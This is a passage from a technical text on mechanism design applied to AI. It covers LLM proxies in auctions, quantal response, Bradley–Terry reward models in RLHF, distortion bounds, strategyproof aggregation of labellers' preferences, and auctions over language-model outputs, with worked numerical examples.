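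*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) uses proxies in a combinatorial auction. Each proxy submits a list of bundles and values. The auctioneer calculates an allocation and prices, and any proxy whose person is dissatisfied submits a new list, until everyone is satisfied. The conventional proxy used for comparison learns only from structured questions, such as what a bundle is worth. It might need 55 questions for a person interested in five bundles from a set of ten items. The best language-model proxy, which can also ask open questions and infer values it hasn't asked about, reached approximately efficient outcomes with up to five times fewer questions.

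These inferred values make the payment problem described above severe, because the auction charges winners the full value their proxy reported. Huang and colleagues therefore multiply every inferred value by 0.75. If a bundle is worth 10 and the proxy guesses 12, it reports 9, and the person gains 1 instead of losing 2. But if the proxy correctly guesses 10, it reports 7.5 and may lose to a rival whose value is 8. The discount prevents a loss only when the guess is no more than a third too high.

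The bidders were also language models, each working from a short written description of a person. A proxy may be able to predict what another language model will say more easily than what a human bidder wants, so it could save fewer questions with people.

A proxy can understand a person's preferences and still make poor decisions in the mechanism. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studies whether standard matching mechanisms work as intended when language models act for people, because a model's choices may depend on its prompt as well as on the person's preferences.

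### Quantal response

When a student's choice contradicts their form, the form may be wrong or the choice may be a slip. Quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, models slips by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the common logit version, the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the option's value and the sum runs over all the options. At λ = 0, people choose at random, and as λ grows, they choose the best option more and more reliably.

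Suppose λ is 0.1 and a student compares the schedules worth 135 and 125 in the earlier example. The student picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the schedule worth 135 is compared with the one worth 110 instead, the probability rises to 92%. Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones. The mechanism of Soumalias and colleagues uses the two-option version of this formula to train its models, so a single surprising answer changes a model without outweighing the rest of the training data.

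In an auction, the value of a bid depends on what others bid, and the other bidders make mistakes too. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities in which everyone responds, with some error, to everyone else's probabilities. *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes how, in the logit version, the equilibrium moves from random choice to a Nash equilibrium as the precision parameter λ increases.

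The model can produce bids that are too high on average even if nobody enjoys winning for its own sake. Suppose team C values a block at 5 in a second-price auction and can bid 3, 5 or 7. The highest rival bid is 2 or 4 with probability 25% each, and 8 with probability 50%. A bid of 3 gains 0.75 on average, while bids of 5 and 7 both gain 1, because the rival never bids between 5 and 7. With λ = 2, C bids 7 in 38% of auctions and 3 in 23%. C overbids more often than it underbids because overbidding doesn't reduce its average gain here.

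Overbidding is common in laboratory auctions. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) reports experiments with 285 participants at the University of East Anglia. In first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, 86% of bids were above the equilibrium prediction. In an auction with a dominant strategy, 39% of bids were too high and only 18% followed that strategy.

People may overbid for reasons other than mistakes. In a first-price auction, a risk-averse bidder has good reason to bid more, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning. Risk aversion can't explain why someone who knows their value would overbid in a second-price auction. Overbidding there suggests that the bidder made a mistake or enjoys winning, but the bid alone doesn't show which.

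### Telling mistakes from preferences

The logit formula depends only on the product of λ and the values, so a student with values twice as far apart and half the λ would make each choice with the same probability. The ranking is also the same, so this hardly matters for picking a single student's best schedule. The scale does matter in an auction, but prices can determine it. Suppose a bidder accepts a bundle half the time at a price of 6 and 73% of the time at a price of 5. The logit formula then gives a value of 6 and a λ of 1.

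That answer still depends on the formula. If the bundle were worth 7 and the bidder habitually underestimated it by 1, we would see the same acceptances, and more data of this kind would not distinguish the two explanations.

In its general form, quantal response adds a random error to the payoff of each option. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that this can fit any pattern of behaviour in any finite game, even with strong restrictions on the errors. For example, suppose option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0, and a person's error in judging A is −2 two-thirds of the time and +4 otherwise. The error averages zero, but the person chooses the worse option two-thirds of the time. A good fit is therefore not evidence for the general model, since the model would have fitted the opposite behaviour as well.

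Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, accept that the errors need restrictions and propose working directly with the functions that turn payoffs into choice probabilities. A regular function must give better options higher probabilities, which rules out the example above and makes the theory testable when payoffs are known. When payoffs are unknown, regularity implies that people prefer whichever option they choose more often, so a consistent mistake still looks like a preference.

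Experimenters can get around much of this by assigning the values. They tell a participant that an item is worth, say, £5 and pay the difference between £5 and the price if the participant wins. Because they know the values, they can identify mistakes from the participant's choices. If participants choose an option worth 135 over one worth 125 in 73% of trials, λ is ln(0.73/0.27)/10, or about 0.1. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by assigning each model a value in the prompt. It compares sealed second-price bids with decisions in an ascending auction that has the same allocation and payment rule. Since the model isn't bidding for a person, a bid that differs from the assigned value can't be the result of misunderstanding a person's wishes.

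Assigned values only partly solve the problem, since participants may still care about risk or about winning. They also remove the task that caused the trouble in course allocation, which is working out what one wants. A student who can bid sensibly when assigned a value of £5 may still be unable to say what a statistics course is worth, so a laboratory estimate of λ may be far too high for the course form.

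A university can't assign values to its students, but it can estimate how often they slip by asking some comparison questions twice, just as the cluster's operator can repeat a measurement. At λ = 0.1, a student would give different answers 39% of the time when the schedules differ by 10 points, and 14% when they differ by 25. This method detects only random slips, because a student who wrongly believes that two courses overlap will give the same answer both times.

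## Training a language model on many people's noisy comparisons

People who rate a language model's answers influence how it will answer everyone, whereas a course form mainly affects the student who fills it in. Developers usually use these ratings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the developer fits the reward model's scores to these choices. As described earlier, the developer then trains the language model to score highly, with a penalty or limit on KL divergence.

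Training a language model on people's comparisons is a mechanism without payments. The comparisons are the reports, and the outcome is a policy, which is the probability that the trained model gives each answer. Welfare is the users' average utility. The developer chooses the policy's payoff, as the cluster's operator did for its own programs, but must build it from other people's noisy reports.

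### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rely on a formula by Bradley and Terry (1952). A person with utilities u(A) and u(B) prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)])).

This is the two-option logit formula from quantal response, with utility scaled so that λ equals 1. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.75%.

When all the comparisons come from one person, the noise is useful. If that person picks A over B in 88% of repeated comparisons, the utility gap under a logistic choice model is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If they never made a slip, they would pick A every time, and the developer couldn't tell a slight preference from a strong one.

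Standard RLHF applies the formula to everyone's comparisons together, as if they all came from one person. Suppose 60% of users favour A by 2 units and 40% favour B by 6 (the numbers in this example and the later ones are invented, except where a source is named). A's supporters pick A 88.1% of the time and B's supporters pick it 0.25% of the time, so A wins

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.529

of all comparisons. The fitted gap is ln(0.529/0.471), which favours A by 0.12. Average utility favours B by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. More data would not help, because it would only measure the 52.9% more precisely.

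*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that training can turn a small error in the scores into a large one in the policy. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often, A scores 0.12 higher than B, and the developer deducts 0.05 from the average score for each unit of KL divergence from the original model. The best policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.12/0.05), so the trained model gives A more than 90% of the time. In the central equation's terms, this is an alignment problem, and a better training algorithm would only make the model give A more reliably. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model would be a separate problem.

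### When noise shows how much people care

The shape of the Bradley–Terry curve explains the failure. Near zero the curve is almost straight, and each unit of gap adds about 25 percentage points to the chance of picking A. In that range, someone who cares three times as much moves the share of wins nearly three times as far. The curve flattens at larger gaps, so a gap of 2 moves a person's choices 38 points away from an even split, while a gap of 6 moves them 49.8 points. B's supporters, who care three times as much as A's, therefore have only 1.3 times the effect.

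If every gap were a tenth as large, choices would be noisier and the fit would be nearly right:

| Gap for A's supporters (60%) | Gap for B's supporters (40%) | Share of wins for A | Fitted gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 52.9% | A by 0.12 | B by 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 47.2% | B by 0.11 | B by 0.12 |

Asking the same people again would help in principle, but the developer would need many hundreds of answers from each of B's supporters to tell a gap of 6 from a gap of 5, because they would pick A only about once in 400 comparisons.

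It is also unclear whether B is the better answer, because the logit formula can't separate strong preferences from consistent choices. The 40% may care no more than anyone else but read the answers more carefully. If their true gap were also 2, average utility would favour A by 0.4 and the fit would have picked the right answer. The case against the standard fit therefore depends on everyone's choices being equally noisy.

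Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, make that assumption and derive how much each person counts in the standard fit. They treat utility as a weighted sum of an answer's features and assume the differences in features between paired answers are normally distributed. The fit then recovers, up to scale, an average of everyone's feature weights in which each person counts in proportion to the variance of their choices. This variance, p(1 − p), is highest for people torn between the answers and close to zero for those who are sure.

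With normally distributed data, a person's weight in the fit falls only in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences, so their total influence on the result levels off and doesn't vanish. Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that, in the limit, the fit ignores the people with the strongest preferences is therefore too strong for such data.

### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves limits on how much this can reduce welfare. It uses a measure from voting theory called *distortion*. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations and given unlimited comparisons. If training has a KL limit, the best achievable policy is subject to the same limit.

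Utilities in their model run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β multiplies the utility gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. They call β the temperature, but a higher β means more consistent choices. The example of A and B fits this model with β = 6 if A is worth 1/3 to its supporters, B is worth 1 to its own, and each is worth 0 to the other side. The average utilities are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so a policy that always gives A has a ratio of 2.

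Their main result is that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For example, suppose β is 4.6, so that people pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. Suppose also that one of many answers is worth 1 to about 19% of users and nothing to the rest, while every other answer is worth 0.1 to the other 81% and nothing to the 19%. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel, so users split about evenly on every pair of answers and the developer can't tell which answer is special. That answer has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, so a developer who guesses will usually pick an answer whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 2.3.

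Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this bound, with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each answer a single score. The best permitted policy is one of those rivals, so its average utility can't be much higher. The proof places the Bradley–Terry curve between two straight lines, and the bound is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope up to the largest possible utility gap.

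The guarantee for standard RLHF is weaker even without a KL limit. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most the square of the same bound, and at least about β when β is large.

| β | How often people pick a worthless answer over a perfect one | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
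| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is again 4.6 and there are three answers, a, b and c. For 4% of users, b is worth 1 and the others nothing. For the remaining 96%, c is worth 1, a is worth 0.22 and b is worth nothing. The average utility of a is 0.21 and that of b is 0.04, and a beats b in 70% of direct comparisons. But if almost all the comparisons are against c, the reward model scores b higher than a, because b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c only 4.6% of the time. If the original model hardly ever gives c, and the KL limit keeps it that way, training shifts the model toward b instead of a.

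That example depends on the compared answers coming from a very different mix than the model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match. They also show that if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded at any β.

Nash learning doesn't fix the problem in the original example. With only two answers, it picks whichever wins more comparisons, which is A. Its ratio of 2 is well within its guarantee of 3.01 for β = 6. Nash learning's advantage is in the worst case, and a developer can't infer from this that it would do better on ordinary data.

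All these results are theorems which assume that everyone has the same β, that the people who compare answers are a random sample of the users, and that training can give the language model any permitted mix of answers to each prompt. They don't account for the fact that real training has to generalise from one prompt to another.

The standard fit is widely used. Gölz and colleagues point out that its formula also ranks the language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The top model could therefore be less useful on average than one ranked below it. They are especially concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because RLHF's worst results depend on how pairs are chosen. They have not shown that any of the site's rankings are wrong.

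### Adding information or assumptions

Aouad and colleagues avoid the bound by assuming that preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. Under this assumption, the answer that wins most comparisons in a pair also has the higher average utility. They train the reward model to predict which answer wins and ignore the margin. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data. Preferences in the 60/40 example are not symmetric, and this method would also pick A there.

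The test of the method used 43,834 pairs of answers and 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, simulated each person using a real person's survey answers. The reward model's disagreement with the average preference fell from about 12% to 8%. Symmetry did not hold in this test, which is encouraging. The language model supplied the preferences, although one heading in the paper refers to "Real Preferences".

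A model could also give different users different answers. If it knew which side each user was on, it could give A to 60% and B to 40%. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) present a method for a developer who knows only which groups each user belongs to. The groups can overlap, and each user makes one comparison. The method matches the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, and the data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the KL limit allows the model to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the bound of Gölz and colleagues still applies.

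Brodkey and colleagues tried this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The ratings were real, but the researchers generated the comparisons from them. These are the average distortions for whichever of six groups did worst:

| Method | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| Group method | 1.08 |
| No training (an equal mix of the four coffees) | 1.12 |
| Their method without groups | 1.25 |
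| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

Training for the whole population raised average welfare but left the worst-off group further from its best option than it was without training. The group method's advantage over no training is small, and the researchers had chosen the groups by judgement after seeing part of the data. The simulated people always picked the coffee they had rated higher, and the theorem gives no guarantee in that case. When the researchers added noise, the group method still did better than the other trained methods. In a second study, with ratings that a language model wrote for invented personas, the worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the group method and 1.36 with Nash learning.

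A developer could also record how long people take to choose. People tend to decide faster when the gap is large, so B's supporters would probably answer more quickly than A's. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) argues that response times make it possible to recover the average preference of an anonymous group whose members disagree. But a quick answer may also come from someone who isn't reading the options.

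The evidence for all these alternatives consists of theorems and simulations, not results from a deployed system.

### Labellers who exaggerate

So far we have assumed that the people who compare answers, usually called labellers, make mistakes but do not lie. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling comparisons can also give them a reason to report strategically. Labellers may want the model to suit their own preferences.

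*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Labeller 1 cares only about one feature of an answer, such as brevity, and labeller 2 cares only about another, such as sources. Answer a scores 0.5 on both, and answer b scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. When comparing answers, labeller 1 pretends to dislike sources as much as they like brevity.

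| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| True value to labeller 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to labeller 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 1's value as reported | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total as reported | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The developer picks b, so without payments labeller 1 gains 0.25 by lying, while labeller 2 loses 0.5. VCG would prevent this by charging labeller 1 the 0.5 that labeller 2 loses, which is more than labeller 1 gains.

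A single labeller can do much more damage in the worst case. Suppose one answer is excellent for everyone except one labeller, who slightly prefers a second answer that is nearly worthless to everyone. If the second answer has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about, that labeller can claim to care intensely about the feature and get the second answer chosen. In the proof, the labeller's claim has to be about as strong as all the other labellers' preferences combined. Scaling every labeller's reported weights to the same overall size would block this trick but not the first one.

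Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labellers, no fully strategyproof method (one in which honesty is a dominant strategy) can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof uses a classical voting theorem, which implies that such a method must follow one labeller's wishes, choose between two fixed answers, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite answer worth 1 to them, and all have the same second choice, worth 0.99. Following one labeller yields total welfare of about 1, while the shared second choice yields 9.9.

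Their alternative is only approximately strategyproof:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each labeller's comparisons, with one weight for each feature of an answer.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each labeller.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three labellers give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2, and it would still be 2 if the third labeller claimed 900. A small incentive to lie remains because estimation errors can change the sign of a median. The bound on what a labeller can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons that labeller makes, so labellers have little to gain, as with mechanisms based on differential privacy.

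The method makes the strong assumption that the policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Under this assumption, only the sign of each median matters, and a labeller who wants more of a feature can't do better than to say so. But the example with brevity and sources violates the assumption, because the briefer answer has fewer sources. Many disagreements about a model's answers are about such trade-offs.

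The method also gives up some welfare. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming the data cover the best policy well, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss by

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. With ten features and 100 labellers, the first term is 0.32. Getting the second term down to the same size would take a million comparisons from each labeller. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the bound offers little reassurance at realistic sizes.

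The first term is too optimistic when preferences are skewed. The proof assumes that the median approaches the average as labellers are added, which is true of symmetric preferences but not in general. If 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of 2 and 40% give it a weight of −6, the median is 2 and the average is −1.2, however many labellers there are. The method would then maximize the feature, even though users would be better off on average with as little of it as possible. Protection against exaggeration, like the flattening Bradley–Terry curve, also limits the influence of people who really do care more.

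### Paying to influence an answer

Payments could let people show how much they care. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) proposes an auction for parties, such as advertisers, that each have their own language model and want to influence a shared answer. At each step, every party submits its preferred probabilities for the next token and a single bid. The auction combines the probabilities and charges the parties.

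Suppose the auction averages the bidders' preferred probabilities, weighted by their bids. An airline wants its name to come next with probability 80%, and a hotel wants the airline's name there with probability 10%. If the airline bids 3 and the hotel bids 1, the airline's name comes next with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 62.5%. If both bid 1, the probability is 45%.

According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), truthful bidding is possible if and only if a higher bid always moves the result towards what the bidder wants, with payments that follow a version of the formula used for pay-per-click auctions. If the airline's value is proportional to its share of the total bids, that formula charges it 0.64 for a share it values at 2.25.

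The auction makes few assumptions about the parties' preferences, but it doesn't correct a party's mistaken estimate of what influence is worth. Under the same assumption of proportional value, an airline that is unsure what influence is worth should bid its expected value, as in a second-price auction. If it overestimates that value, it will buy too much influence. The proposal's demonstration on a real language model shows that the combined output can be sensible, but it doesn't show how paying bidders would behave. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) objects that bidding on every token requires a lot of communication, and suggests bidding on the finished answer instead.

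Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several schemes that other researchers have proposed for extending VCG payments to RLHF, and argue that payments are often impractical there. If the developer estimates VCG prices from comparisons, errors in the other labellers' reward models also carry over into each labeller's price. The estimated prices are in units of choice noise, not money. A fitted gap of 0.12 could be worth a penny to one labeller and £100 to another, so the developer would have to ask at least some questions that involve prices.
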